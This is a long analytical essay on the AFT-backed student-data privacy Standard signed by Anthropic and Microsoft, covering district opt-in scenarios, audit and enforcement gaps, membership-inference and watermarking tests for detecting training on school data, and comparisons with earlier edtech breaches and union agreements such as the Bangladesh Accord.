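Suppose a district with 620 teachers accepted Anthropic's K-12 terms in September. It can authorize teachers to use identifiable student records if its policies and state law allow it. Anthropic's data protections already apply, but the district should assume that the Standard does not yet apply and should request a signed amendment now instead of waiting for January.

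Anthropic starts each district with 500 seats, so this district must ask for more before it moves teachers into its account. It then opens a 30-day window in which teachers who already have Claude accounts on the district's email domain choose what to transfer. If a teacher does nothing, Anthropic closes her existing account and deletes its contents. A window that opened on 14 December would close on 13 January and span the winter break. The local union could reasonably ask for a better date, direct notice to every teacher, and help with exporting lesson plans.

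The district should also plan for 30 July 2028, when free access is due to end. Under the addendum, a customer that renews or makes a new purchase accepts any material changes Anthropic has made to its terms by then. The Academy's agreement expires about three months later. A district could be negotiating both price and privacy terms that summer, and it will be in a stronger position if the Standard is already in its contract.

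### A teacher with a free account and no district agreement

A teacher in a district of 400 students uses a free account. She can ask Claude for a lesson on fractions, and Anthropic may not train on her request or the answer. But the Standard does not apply to her account, and she should keep identifiable student work out of it unless her school or district authorizes that use.

The teacher's best option is to ask the district to sign up and then request the Standard. If nobody there can manage the technical steps, written permission to use specified student records would at least deal with FERPA. She might also keep copies of her lesson plans somewhere else, because she could lose them if the district joins later and she misses the notice.

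An AFT local cannot opt in for a teacher, because the Academy's contract lets districts make the request and a local is not a district. The local can press the school board to make the request, which may be the most useful thing it can do under this agreement.

### A school using another company's app

The third case is a middle school that uses MagicSchool, which offers more than 80 tools for teachers and a separate space for students. According to The District Filing (2026), an online profile of school software, MagicSchool sends tasks to models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google depending on the job. A student who asks for feedback on a paragraph might get it from Claude one day and Gemini the next, and may be unable to tell which.

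The Standard does not cover this use, even when Claude writes the answer. The district's contract is with MagicSchool, which has not announced that it has signed the Standard. The district has to examine the data privacy addendum that MagicSchool publishes. It should ask which companies receive students' text, whether any of them may keep it or train on it, and how much notice the district gets before MagicSchool adds another company.

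For students, this gap matters more than the general-purpose exclusion, because they use AI in school largely through products like this one. The AFT could narrow it by getting the app makers to sign, or the next version of the Standard could require Anthropic to pass on the training ban to any customer that sells a Claude-based product to schools. Anthropic could do this through the conditions it already sets for companies that build on its models.

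### How many schools the agreements cover

No public count shows how many districts have added the Standard to a contract with either company.

The closest figure for Anthropic is the "thousands" of schools in the AFT's announcement. The union has not published a list of the schools or explained how it counted them. The United States has roughly 100,000 public schools, so even 5,000 would be about one in twenty. Anthropic's offering for districts had been open for less than eleven weeks when the union announced the figure. If the figure counts schools in districts that had accepted Anthropic's K-12 terms, it measures the company's customers, not the districts that have opted in.

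Microsoft has made its protections available to every district in the country since 1 November, but districts have not necessarily adopted them. Anthropic has named one large district, Detroit, where it is piloting an evaluation of Claude for Teachers this fall. The evaluation covers teachers' well-being and practice, and does not indicate whether Detroit has asked for the Standard.

Earlier student-data contracts spread because they were very easy to join. The Student Data Privacy Consortium, a network of state alliances of school districts, publishes a standard agreement with a general offer attached. Once a company has signed the offer with one district, others in the state can accept the same terms by adding a signature. The consortium's public registry lists tens of thousands of signed agreements. OpenAI has used statewide agreements to similar effect for ChatGPT for Teachers. Anthropic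 could attach the Standard to a similar offer, which would spare a small district most of the legal work.

The registry also lets anyone look up which districts have signed with which company. Microsoft's copy of the Standard does not require the company to report how many districts have opted in, so the Academy may not know the number.

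## Checking compliance and acting on a breach

Outsiders have almost no reliable way to find out whether an AI company has trained a model on school data. The Standard therefore depends mainly on the company's own records and the honesty of its officers. If a breach comes to light, the Academy can demand a correction, withdraw the company's recognition under the Standard and go to court. A district can sue under its own contract, but as long as Claude for Teachers is free, Anthropic's ordinary terms would probably limit the damages to $100.

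Most of the clauses discussed here come from the version the National Academy for AI Instruction signed with Microsoft. Three of them also appear in the confirmed part of Anthropic's copy: the two-year term, the Academy's right to end the company's participation after an uncured material breach, and the definition of a data breach.

### The officer's statement and the company's records

The check aimed most directly at training is a written statement signed by a senior officer of the company. The officer must confirm that the company used no covered data for training outside the safety exception in the previous twelve months, and that nothing derived from the data has passed from safety systems into another model. The company must provide the statement only if the Academy asks for it, although the heading reads "Annual Confirmation Required".

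A false statement could expose the company to a claim for misrepresentation as well as breach of contract, so the officer has a good reason to have someone check. But an honest officer can report only what the staff know. One team might copy a folder of old conversations into a dataset without realizing that some came from teachers. The clause doesn't require the officer to describe the check. Another union could ask for this sentence: "The statement shall describe the records searched, who searched them and any exceptions found."

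The company must also log its employees' access to covered data, keep the logs for at least 180 days and let the Academy query them. These logs may be the best evidence the contract provides, because anyone assembling a training set has to read the data first. But the officer's statement covers twelve months, and the logs may cover only six. If the Academy received a statement in December and doubted it, the logs from the previous spring could already be gone. Requiring the company to keep the logs for at least two years would solve this.

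Districts have a separate right to audit Anthropic under the *U.S. K-12 Data Processing Agreement* (2026), which is part of the company's K-12 terms. A district may do one audit every twelve months, or more if there are signs of non-compliance, and both sides must first agree on its scope and length. The district pays for the audit. It also pays Anthropic's costs, unless the audit is required by law or follows a security breach. The district may use the results only to meet regulatory requirements or confirm compliance, so it might not be free to share them with the union. These terms were already in place when the product launched in July, so the unions did not win them in November.

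A small district could not afford to inspect an AI company's training systems. A state agency acting for 200 districts might be able to, if Anthropic agreed to let the inspection cover them.

### Certifications, security tests and the equity study

The Standard requires four independent certifications, plus a federal security authorization if a customer needs one. SOC 2 Type II is an auditor's report on whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. The other three are international standards for managing information security (ISO 27001), privacy (ISO 27701) and AI (ISO 42001). A company still working toward one of them may sign if it gives a target date.

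Both signatories seem to have needed this allowance. Microsoft lacks the AI certification. Anthropic's help page for commercial products lists SOC 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 but not ISO 27701, the privacy standard. Unless Anthropic has since obtained that certification, its copy should contain a target date for it.

These certifications show that a company manages data in an orderly way, but they are weak evidence about training. In a SOC 2 examination, the auditor works from the company's own description of its system and controls. For example, in the *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) on METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the auditor assessed whether the description met set criteria and whether its controls were suitably designed. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked. But if the description has no control that keeps school data out of training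 sets, the auditor has little reason to look for one. The Academy is entitled to the reports on request, and it should check the description for such a control before reading the auditor's opinion.

Someone at the Academy also has to track expiry dates. Microsoft's SOC 2 entry gives a renewal date of 30 September 2025 and a "bridge letter", the company's own assurance that its controls have not changed materially since the last audit, that ran through August 2026. The parties signed on 7 September, when even that assurance was a week out of date.

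At least once a year, the company must commission a penetration test, in which outside specialists try to break into its systems, and give the Academy a summary within 30 days. The test could reveal that a stranger can steal student records, but not that employees with legitimate access had used those records to train a model.

The public trust page must list current certifications, recent audit summaries and known security incidents that affected education customers. The company must update it at least quarterly, so an incident in early January might not appear until the end of March. The equity study would provide no information about training, because the contract gives its researchers no access to covered data.

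Smith told Gioino that "sunshine transparency" was the best medicine for any company, and Gioino reported that Microsoft faces audit rights under the Standard. The Academy can see certification reports, and it can review records of processing under the safety exception, subject to confidentiality and legal privilege. But it has no general right to send its own auditor to inspect how the company builds its models.

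The duty to report a breach may not cover training either. The Standard defines a breach as unauthorized access to covered data, or its unauthorized disclosure, alteration or destruction. The company must report a hacker who steals essays, but if managers approve training on those essays, it could say that its staff had authorized access and there was no "Breach" to report. The Academy could reply that nobody can authorize access for a forbidden purpose, but the wording leaves this unclear. Another union should define any prohibited training as a reportable breach.

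### Looking for school data in the model itself

Sparks wrote in September that teachers often have no way of knowing whether a model was trained on their work. Researchers have developed tests that look for traces of particular texts in a finished model. A good test might eventually help the Academy, but no current test would let a teacher prove that a company had used her lesson plan.

The most common method is membership inference, which tests whether a given text was in the training data. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and it usually predicts text from its training data better than comparable new text. A tester therefore measures how well the model predicts the document and flags unusually good predictions. But some documents are easy to predict even if the model wasn't trained on them, such as a permission slip for a museum trip, which resembles thousands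 of others.

Some tests correct for this by comparing the model with an earlier version that wasn't trained on the text. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) uses this comparison and focuses on the places where the model predicts the wrong word. If further training raised the probability of the correct word even there, the model was probably trained on the text. The test detected 66.3 percent of the training texts while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the others. An earlier method detected 17.5 percent at the same rate of false alarms.

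These figures come from favorable conditions. The researchers used GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on a small collection of Wikipedia text. They also had the original model for comparison. A teachers' union has no copy of Claude from before a suspected training run, and commercial chatbots often don't reveal the probabilities that such a test needs. An essay that appeared once among the trillions of words in a large model's training data would also leave a much fainter trace.

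Even a test that wrongly flags only 1 percent of unused documents becomes unreliable when a union tests many of them. If a teacher tested 28 essays and the company had used none of them, the test would still have about a one-in-four chance of flagging at least one. If a district tested 10,000 documents and the company had trained on 100 of them, the test would correctly flag about 66 and wrongly flag about 99, so most of the flags would be false. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control*, found that existing methods give only limited guarantees about the share of flags that are false. They propose a procedure that can be added to an existing test to control that share.

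School documents make the problem worse because they resemble each other. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) considers an auditor who uses membership inference to persuade a judge that a company misused sensitive data. It finds that the tests often flag texts that merely resemble training data, and that the company could discredit the auditor by demonstrating this. A model trained on published essays about *Romeo and Juliet* might assign a high probability to a ninth grader's essay on the same play even if that essay was never in its training data.

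*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) makes a more basic objection. An accuser needs to know how often the test would lead to a false accusation against this particular company. Measuring that requires a version of the company's model that had certainly not seen the text, and only the company could make one. The paper accepts three kinds of evidence as sound: randomly chosen marker text, watermarked data, and the extraction of training data from the model. For example, Claude would be very unlikely to reproduce two paragraphs of an unpublished essay word for word by chance.

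A union could plant marker text fairly cheaply. It would write 1,000 similar sentences, each with a different invented name or number, and have a computer choose one at random. A teacher would put that sentence in a lesson plan on the covered product, while a notary kept the full list sealed. When the company released a new model, the union would measure how predictable each of the 1,000 sentences was to the model. If the model had not been trained on the planted sentence, that sentence would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking as the most predictable.

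Watermarking spreads the marker through a whole collection instead of hiding it in one sentence. The owner rewrites the texts so that their wording carries a faint statistical pattern tied to a secret key, then looks for that pattern in the model's output. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) tested this on models fine-tuned on watermarked data. In one set of tests on three collections, the probability of getting a signal as strong as the one detected by chance ranged from about two in ten million to eight in a million. The method also flagged none of the 12 combinations of model and dataset in which the model had not seen the watermarked text. But with only 12 tests, a method that wrongly flagged one model in five would still pass them all about 7 percent of the time.

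*Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) adds a mathematical limit on the rate of false accusations and needs only the model's answers. The researchers tested it on four models and three datasets. It still worked when only part of the training data carried the watermark and when the text had been lightly edited. Like *Leave No TRACE*, it detects fine-tuning on a collection, which is much easier than finding a few lesson plans in all of a model's training data.

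A district could not reasonably rewrite its students' essays to carry a watermark, but the Academy could watermark its own unpublished training materials. A negative result with any marker would not prove that the company had kept its promise. Marker tests cannot detect forbidden benchmarking, because it leaves no trace in the model. Anthropic's K-12 terms also forbid customers to "reverse engineer" its services, and the company might say that this ban covers marker tests.

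A contract could remove several of these obstacles. A hypothetical clause might read: "The Academy may place marker text in any covered product. On request, the company shall calculate each released model's scores for every text on a sealed list supplied by the Academy." The company would not have to disclose its model or training data, and the calculation would take little time. For now, a breach is most likely to be discovered through an employee's disclosure, a regulator's investigation, or documents that a court orders the company to produce.

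### What a district can recover

A district that has added the Standard to its own contract can end the contract and seek damages over a material breach that the vendor fails to fix. Neither right is worth much against Anthropic while its product is free. The K-12 terms already let customers leave without giving a reason, although a public district can do so only if state law gives it that right, and it must give 30 days' notice.

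The same terms limit Anthropic's liability to $100 or the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months, whichever is greater. Anthropic offers Claude for Teachers free through 30 July 2028, so the limit for a district that pays nothing is $100, or about 16 cents per teacher in a district with 620 teachers. The terms also exclude indirect losses, and a lawyer for the company might argue that these include the cost of notifying families.

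The addendum for public schools replaces California law with the law of the district's own state but leaves the limit on liability in place. Adding the Standard probably doesn't remove the limit either, since it gives districts the remedies "available under its agreement". State law might override the limit, especially for deliberate misconduct. A district would do better to negotiate an exception: "The limit on liability does not apply to a breach of the Standard, and the company shall pay the reasonable cost of investigating the breach and notifying families."

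A district with a dispute must give notice and try to settle it. After 45 days, either side can take it to a single arbitrator in San Francisco, unless the district's state prohibits such arbitration. The terms rule out class actions, so 50 districts with the same complaint would each have to bring their own case. The terms still let a district seek an injunction, which may be worth far more than the $100 because it is a court order that could require Anthropic to stop using the district's data.

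A district that has not added the Standard to its contract cannot enforce it. Gioino reported Smith as saying at a press briefing that Microsoft's protections would take effect for every district on 1 November, whether or not the district acted, but a district relying on this would have only that remark to support its case.

### What the Academy and the AFT can do

The Academy can enforce the company's commitments directly. After it alleges a breach, the two sides must discuss a remedy in good faith, and the company gets a "reasonable" time to fix the problem. If they disagree about the breach, the deadline or the quality of the fix, senior representatives must meet before the Academy can act further. The Academy or the AFT may then revoke the company's participation in the Standard and announce it publicly. A company whose participation is revoked must say so on its trust page and post the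 statements from the Academy and the AFT.

If the company withholds a required document, the Academy can also pause its own use of the product after the same process. A pause might matter to the company, which wants its product in the Academy's workshops.

The Academy can skip these steps and seek an immediate injunction when necessary to stop ongoing material harm, prohibited training or a serious threat to students. A judge would want evidence that training was happening or about to happen, and the Academy would struggle to get it without an admission or a leak.

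The contract sets no limit on damages owed to the Academy, but it also sets no fixed payment for a breach, so the Academy would have to prove its loss. If a company trained a model on a million student essays, the harm would fall on students and teachers, and the Academy's own loss might be close to zero. A union could ask for a fixed payment for each breach. The amount would need to be a reasonable estimate of the harm, because courts generally refuse to enforce a sum meant only to punish.

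Two clauses narrow these remedies. If the company fails to produce its guide for families or pay for the equity study, the Academy must go through the discussion and cure process and may use only the remedies listed there. Districts and families cannot enforce either promise.

Another clause requires the company to defend the Academy or the AFT if a district or a user sues them over harm arising directly from a covered product, and to pay any final judgment. In return, the company controls the defense and any settlement. That could be awkward if the Academy were accusing the company of a breach at the time.

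### What a teacher or parent can do

Teachers and parents are not parties to the Standard and have no stated right to enforce it. They might argue that the contract exists for their benefit, a ground on which New York courts sometimes let outsiders sue. The preamble supports this argument because it gives the protection of children as the contract's only purpose. The parties also expressly barred outside claims in only two places, which may imply that they did not mean to bar them elsewhere. But a court would probably reject the claim, because the parties listed who may enforce the terms and did not include teachers or parents.

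The Standard does not cover a teacher with an individual account, but if Anthropic broke its own promise not to train on her content, she could bring a claim in arbitration. She could recover at most $100, which is probably less than the filing fee. A colleague using a district account has no contract with Anthropic and would have to ask the district to act.

Parents can complain to the district, which controls the records, or to a regulator. In New York, the Education Department's chief privacy officer can bar a contractor that mishandled student data from receiving more for up to five years. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can act against companies that make false public promises. Anthropic has promised publicly not to train on teachers' conversations, so a regulator could pursue a breach without relying on the Standard.

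### A breach discovered on 1 March 2027

This hypothetical example assumes that Anthropic's copy contains Microsoft's enforcement clauses. A contractor's engineer has copied teachers' prompts from several districts without permission, and Anthropic has fine-tuned a model on them. All the districts have added the Standard to their contracts.

- **Monday 1 March, 9 a.m.** Anthropic learns what happened. Because the engineer had no permission, this is plainly a data breach.
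- **Wednesday 3 March, 9 a.m.** The 48-hour deadline in Anthropic's own data agreement expires.
- **Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m.** The Standard's 72-hour deadline expires. Both deadlines concern notice to the districts. No clause requires Anthropic to tell the Academy unless the Academy's own data was affected.
- **Monday 8 March.** A district tells its local union, which alerts the Academy. The Academy writes to Anthropic, alleging a breach of contract. It could also ask a court that day to stop Anthropic from using the model.
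- **March to June.** Anthropic deletes the copied prompts within a week. It proposes to keep the model in service until a replacement is ready in August. The Academy considers this too slow, but it may not revoke Anthropic's participation merely because the work is unfinished, as long as the company is pursuing it diligently.
- **Monday 14 June.** Senior representatives meet and fail to agree on whether Anthropic has been diligent. The contract sets no deadline for this meeting.
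- **Monday 21 June.** The Academy decides to revoke and sends Anthropic its draft announcement.
- **Monday 28 June.** The company's five business days to comment end, and the Academy can publish the next day.

By then 120 days have passed since the discovery. The statement must be accurate and must not describe a disputed matter as finally decided. If there had been serious ongoing harm, the Academy could have published without waiting the five days.

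The cure period causes the longest delay in this example. One fixed period would not suit every breach, because a company can delete a file in an hour but may need months to replace a model. A better clause would set separate deadlines, such as five days to stop using the data, 30 days to withdraw any model trained on it, and 14 days for senior representatives to meet.

The wording of the comment period is also ambiguous. The clause on revocation covers "any proposed public statement identifying the AI Provider", which a company could argue includes ordinary criticism. The context suggests that the parties meant only announcements about revocation. A union that regularly criticizes technology companies would be safer with a clause explicitly limited to those announcements.

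### The two-year term and the company's right to leave

The Microsoft agreement lets the company end its participation on 60 days' written notice without giving a reason. If Anthropic has the same right and had given notice on 8 March in the example, its participation would have ended on 7 May, more than a month before the senior representatives met. A company has to post a notice on the trust page only if the Academy or the AFT has removed it, so it could avoid posting one by resigning first. The AFT could still tell the press why it thought the company had left.

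The general terms at the end of the agreement let the company leave without a breach, but the Academy has no matching right. The two-year term is therefore closer to a maximum than a guarantee. The wording is also untidy, because the opening pages set the term at two years while the general terms refer to "the term specified in the applicable service agreement".

The company would still have some obligations after resigning. The bans on training with covered data and on selling it continue indefinitely. The company must keep deleting data at a district's direction for at least two years, and longer if it still holds any. It must report later data breaches, though the text is inconsistent about for how long, and it must let districts export their data for at least 30 days before deletion. Districts that have put the Standard in their own contracts keep those terms, and Anthropic may not cancel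 a public district's order for convenience. The Academy could still sue over a breach from before the company left.

But most of the duties that would help anyone check on the company end with the agreement, including the officer's annual statement, the certifications, the penetration tests and the trust page. The Academy could no longer demand a signed statement that the company was obeying the training ban, even though the ban itself would last forever. Another union could correct this by adding one sentence: "The duty to provide the annual statement continues for as long as the company holds covered data or uses any model trained while it held such data."

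### How a grievance under a labor contract compares

The Standard's cover carries the words "Fully Enforceable", and Gioino quoted Weingarten as calling the Microsoft agreement "iron-clad" and "with real teeth". Oh Min-gyu, the South Korean labor researcher, has compared the Anthropic agreement's terms to those of a collective agreement. If that comparison also holds for enforcement, the Academy should be about as able to enforce the agreement against Anthropic as the UFT is to enforce its contract against New York City's schools.

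If a principal violates the UFT's contract by assigning a teacher an extra class, the teacher or the union can file a grievance, which moves through a series of steps with deadlines. If management rejects the grievance, the union can take the case to an arbitrator, whose decision binds both sides. Courts rarely overturn these decisions.

| | Grievance under a New York teachers' contract | Breach of the Standard |
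|---|---|---|
| Who can start | A teacher or the union | The Academy or the AFT, or a district under its own contract |
| Access to evidence | The employer must give the union relevant information | The Academy can request the officer's statement, certification reports and some records |
| Who decides | An arbitrator | Nobody, until one side goes to court |
| Deadlines | Set in the contract for each step | A "reasonable" time to cure and no deadline for escalation |
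| Usual result | An order to undo the action, often with back pay | A correction, revocation, an injunction or proven damages |
| After the contract ends | Terms generally continue until a new contract | Most duties end, but the bans on training and selling continue |

The most important difference between a union contract and the Standard is probably that a union contract sends disputed grievances to a neutral arbitrator. Under the Standard, a company that disputes a breach can keep discussing it until the Academy either revokes the company's participation or sues. A lawsuit against a large AI company could consume much of the Academy's budget.

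New York's Taylor Law generally requires public employers to honor an expired labor contract until the parties agree on a new one. A school system cannot escape a grievance by ending its contract with the UFT on 60 days' notice.

A union must also represent its members fairly, and a teacher can bring a legal claim if the union ignores her grievance for arbitrary reasons. The Academy owes teachers no such duty. It could decide not to pursue a breach by a company that helps fund it, and no teacher could force it to act.

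The Standard does have some advantages over a labor contract. The Academy can seek an injunction on the first day, whereas a union normally has to finish grievance arbitration, which can take more than a year, before going to court. A correction by Anthropic could protect teachers across the country, while an arbitrator's award binds only one employer. The training ban also lasts indefinitely, as few clauses in a labor contract do.

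The Standard is an enforceable contract, so it binds Anthropic as fully in law as a labor contract binds a school district, but it binds the company less tightly in practice. An arbitration clause would come closest to fixing this. The Academy could propose one at renewal: "If senior representatives do not resolve a dispute within 30 days, either party may submit it to binding arbitration, and the company may not withdraw while the case is pending."

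### When education companies broke earlier promises

Outside observers are divided over the unions' dealings with AI companies. A commentary carried by the National Education Policy Center (NEPC) at the University of Colorado described AI companies as "addicted to datasets". It also mocked Weingarten for working with Anthropic on a standard instead of opposing its product, though it was written before the unions and Anthropic reached their agreement. Fairplay, the children's advocacy group, applauded the unions for the Microsoft agreement, Common Dreams reported. Earlier cases give some reason to be skeptical, because companies that broke privacy promises to schools often faced only small penalties, sometimes years later.

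Illuminate Education is the closest precedent because it had signed the Student Privacy Pledge, a voluntary standard from which it could be expelled. The company sold software for tracking grades and attendance. In December 2021 a hacker got into its databases with the login of an employee who had left more than three years earlier. The breach exposed data on about 10 million students, including roughly 820,000 current and former students in New York City. City officials accused the company of falsely assuring them that it encrypted all of its student data.

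New York City disclosed the breach in March 2022 and told schools in May to stop using Illuminate's products. In August the Future of Privacy Forum, which ran the pledge, removed Illuminate, the first company it had expelled. In November 2025 Illuminate agreed to pay $5.1 million to New York, California and Connecticut. The Federal Trade Commission announced its own case a month later, with an order to improve security and delete unneeded data but no fine.

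The customer acted within two months of disclosing the breach, the pledge's organizers within five, and the regulators after more than three and a half years. Expulsion somewhat damaged the company's reputation but did not help students. The Standard would have been stronger than the pledge in some respects. It requires companies to cut off a departing employee's access within 24 hours, which should have stopped this attack. Its yearly penetration tests and certifications might also have exposed the weakness. Its terms are also enforceable in court.

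Other cases ended in modest penalties or none.

| Company | What regulators alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Collected data from New Mexico children through its school products without proper parental consent | A $3.8 million settlement in 2021 |
| Chegg, a homework and study service | Failed to protect users' data as promised, leading to four security breaches | A federal order, final in 2023, with no fine |
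| Edmodo, a classroom platform | Collected children's data without valid consent and used it for advertising | A $6 million penalty in 2023, suspended because the company could not pay |
| College Board, which runs the SAT | Shared data on more than 237,000 New York students with colleges and scholarship programs | A $750,000 payment in 2024 |

The College Board's payment came to about $3 per student. Chegg and Illuminate paid no federal fine, partly because the commission generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice. To do so, it needs a more specific law, such as the children's privacy law it used against Edmodo.

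None of these cases involved a company secretly training a large AI model on school data, so they are an imperfect guide to what would happen to Anthropic or Microsoft. Hacks and advertising also leave more visible traces than training does. But Edmodo's order contained a remedy that the Standard lacks. The commission required the company to delete the data it had collected improperly and any models or algorithms it had built with that data. Under the Standard, the Academy would have to argue that a proper cure includes withdrawing the model, and the company could answer that deleting the training files was enough. A union can avoid that argument by writing the commission's remedy into the contract: "The company shall stop using and delete any model trained in breach of this agreement."

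## Comparing union agreements with companies that are not the employer

The best evidence that a union can bind a company that does not employ its members comes from clothing factories in Bangladesh. In 2013, unions signed an agreement with foreign brands that led to tens of thousands of safety repairs, which independent engineers checked. American unions' earlier agreements with AI companies, most of which are partnerships on training, have produced few results that an outsider could measure.

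### The AFL-CIO and Microsoft

The AFL-CIO, the labor federation that includes the AFT, announced its partnership with Microsoft on 11 December 2023. Microsoft (2023) promised to teach union leaders and workers about AI, let them give feedback directly to its developers, and work with the federation on public policy. The company planned learning sessions for early 2024 and workshops for particular occupations through 2026.

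The federation had little to withhold from Microsoft except political goodwill. GeekWire, a technology news site, traced Microsoft's friendlier approach to unions to 2022, when the company needed regulators to approve its $68.7 billion purchase of the game maker Activision Blizzard. Good relations with labor also set Microsoft apart from Amazon, which unions were picketing. But the purchase closed two months before the AI partnership began, so Microsoft no longer needed labor's support to complete it.

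The announcement set no limits on Microsoft's AI products and gave the federation no way to enforce the promises about them. Its firmest term was Microsoft's promise to stay neutral when workers organized, which built on a 2022 agreement with the Communications Workers of America. More than a thousand workers at Activision and its Blizzard division unionized in 2024, but the 2022 agreement already covered them, so the AI partnership deserves little credit.

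The CWA also won AI terms from Microsoft as an employer. At ZeniMax, a game company Microsoft owns, management must tell the union when AI may affect its members' work, and must bargain over the effects if the union asks. The AFL-CIO's announcement with Microsoft contains no terms that specific.

There are few signs of what the partnership changed in Microsoft's products. In 2024 union leaders spent two days with Microsoft executives at a summit closed to the press. When GeekWire asked how workers' feedback would influence products, Microsoft president Brad Smith cited work with the AFT on automating teachers' routine tasks, such as turning Word documents into PowerPoint slides. Microsoft might well have built that without a union. In *Can unions power the AI economy?* (Brady, 2026), AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler said the two sides now work together in areas such as training and policies for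 responsible AI, but the interview gives no figures for workers trained or products changed.

The partnership's most important result may be the Standard. When the Academy opened in July 2025, Weingarten told AFT members that Microsoft had worked with their union for much of the previous few years through the AFL-CIO partnership. Microsoft signed the Standard 33 months after the partnership began. Other events in between, including Microsoft's funding of the Academy, may also have contributed, but the partnership at least gave the AFT regular access to the people it later bargained with.

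### SAG-AFTRA's agreements with voice companies

Performers can withhold the good recordings that an AI voice company needs to sell a convincing copy of an actor's voice. They can also withhold permission, which the company needs if it wants customers who worry about lawsuits.

The actors' union SAG-AFTRA reached an agreement in January 2024 with Replica Studios, a company that makes synthetic voices. It let members license digital replicas of their voices for video games. According to Loeb & Loeb's *SAG-AFTRA Signs Agreement for Use of AI Voices in Internal Development* (2024), the agreement covers scripted dialogue and a game company's internal research. It excludes AI-generated "situational dialogue", which the parties left for separate negotiation. It defines a replica as a model that is trained on recordings of particular people and has features that identify them. The agreement might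 therefore not cover a voice blended from dozens of actors if none of them is recognizable.

The SAG-AFTRA agreement set minimum terms and required the performer's consent. The union also said that performers must be able to opt out of continued use of their replicas in new works. The teachers' agreement gives individuals no such choice. A teacher in a district that uses Claude for Teachers cannot withdraw her old prompts from the district's account.

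Many voice actors objected to how the union made the deal. The union said that "affected members" of its voice-acting community had approved it, but PC Gamer reported that many experienced performers felt nobody had listened to them. The law firm Lewis Silkin noted that many performers said on social media that the union had not consulted them on the terms. Labor law usually leaves contract approval to a union's own rules, and most unions let members vote on contracts with their employers. A union could hold a similar vote on a vendor agreement. There is no public sign that AFT or UFT members voted on either AI company's agreement.

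Later in 2024 the union made agreements with two more companies. Narrativ runs an online marketplace where performers can license replicas of their voices for audio advertisements. They set their own price above a minimum and approve each advertisement. Ethovox, which voice actors helped found, planned to build a general voice model from recordings by performers, who would share in the revenue.

SAG-AFTRA has not published how many members licensed a voice under these agreements or what they earned. Whether Replica was still operating in late 2026 is also unconfirmed. That matters more for a voice than for most kinds of data, because a small company that fails may sell its assets, which could include models of performers' voices. A union negotiating with a start-up should require it to delete these models if it closes, and to get each performer's consent before transferring their voice model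 to a buyer.

The union relied on bargaining with employers for its main protections, while its agreements with the voice companies set terms for performers who wanted to license their voices. In July 2024 it began a strike of more than ten months against video game employers, largely over AI. The strike forced employers to accept terms they had resisted, and in July 2025 members approved the resulting contract, which has rules on consent and disclosure for digital replicas.

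### Other agreements with AI developers in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 SAG-AFTRA obtained a public commitment from OpenAI without a formal contract. Users of Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, had made clips with the actor Bryan Cranston's voice and likeness without his consent. Cranston took the matter to the union, and OpenAI then issued a joint statement with him, the union and several talent agencies, expressing regret and saying it had strengthened its safeguards. The union could threaten bad publicity and support for new legislation, and it got a response within weeks. But a joint statement gives performers much less to enforce than a signed contract would.

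Construction unions have more to withhold from AI developers. North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU) is an alliance of unions whose members include the electricians and pipefitters who build data centers. Those members generally work for construction firms, not for the AI companies. OpenAI's plans would require about 20 percent more skilled tradespeople than now exist, according to GBCA, a contractors' association.

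OpenAI and the building trades announced a partnership in March 2026 to expand apprenticeships and, in NABTU's words (2026), ensure that the construction "supports union careers". Axios' *OpenAI bets on union labor to scale AI infrastructure* (2026) described the company's ambitions as dependent on skilled builders. GBCA reported that OpenAI is putting $1.5 million into training and recruitment. That is about 50 cents for each of the roughly three million workers the building trades represent.

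Microsoft followed in April with free AI courses and credentials for union craft workers, according to Axios' *Microsoft partners with construction unions on AI boom* (2026). In August Meta announced a national partnership with the same unions to build its data centers. The Washington Examiner's *Meta partners with trade unions to build AI data centers* (2026) called the partnership the first of its kind.

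These partnerships could benefit construction workers greatly, but they concern jobs and training rather than how AI products treat the people who use them. Construction unions already have a strong way to bind a client that does not employ their members. In a project labor agreement, the owner of a site requires every contractor there to follow the same labor terms, and an arbitrator typically settles disputes. A company's general promise to support union careers is much weaker unless the company backs it with project labor agreements for particular sites.

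### How the Bangladesh Accord bound the brands

Rana Plaza, a building full of garment factories near Dhaka, collapsed on 24 April 2013, killing more than 1,100 people. Workers had seen cracks in the walls the day before, but managers ordered them back inside. Brands that bought clothes from such factories had long relied on voluntary codes of conduct and private audits. Claeson (2015) describes a series of fatal fires and collapses in Bangladeshi factories that large brands and retailers had audited and certified as compliant.

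Unions had proposed a binding safety agreement before the Rana Plaza disaster. By late 2012 two companies, the American clothing group PVH and the German retailer Tchibo, had signed an early version, but it needed four companies to take effect. After the disaster, unions and consumer campaigners could threaten very damaging publicity for any brand that refused to sign. More than 180 brands eventually signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, Claeson reports. The union parties were two global federations, IndustriALL and UNI, and Bangladeshi unions.

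The brands did not own the factories or employ the garment workers, but they decided where to place orders, and the Accord relied on that power. A brand had to require its suppliers to accept inspections and make repairs, and to stop buying from those that refused. It also had to negotiate prices or other terms that made the repairs affordable. Each company paid toward the program in proportion to how much it bought from Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year, for five years.

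A steering committee with equal numbers of union and company seats ran the program. Its neutral chair was a representative of the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency. The committee appointed a chief safety inspector who was independent of the brands, the factories and the unions. Engineers inspected each factory for structural, fire and electrical hazards. The Accord then published their reports and each factory's progress on repairs, so anyone could check whether a particular building still lacked fire doors.

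If a union accused a brand of breaking the agreement, the steering committee had 21 days to decide the case by majority vote. Either side could then take it to binding arbitration. The winner could enforce the award in the courts of the brand's home country, even though the factory was in Bangladesh, under a treaty that most countries have joined.

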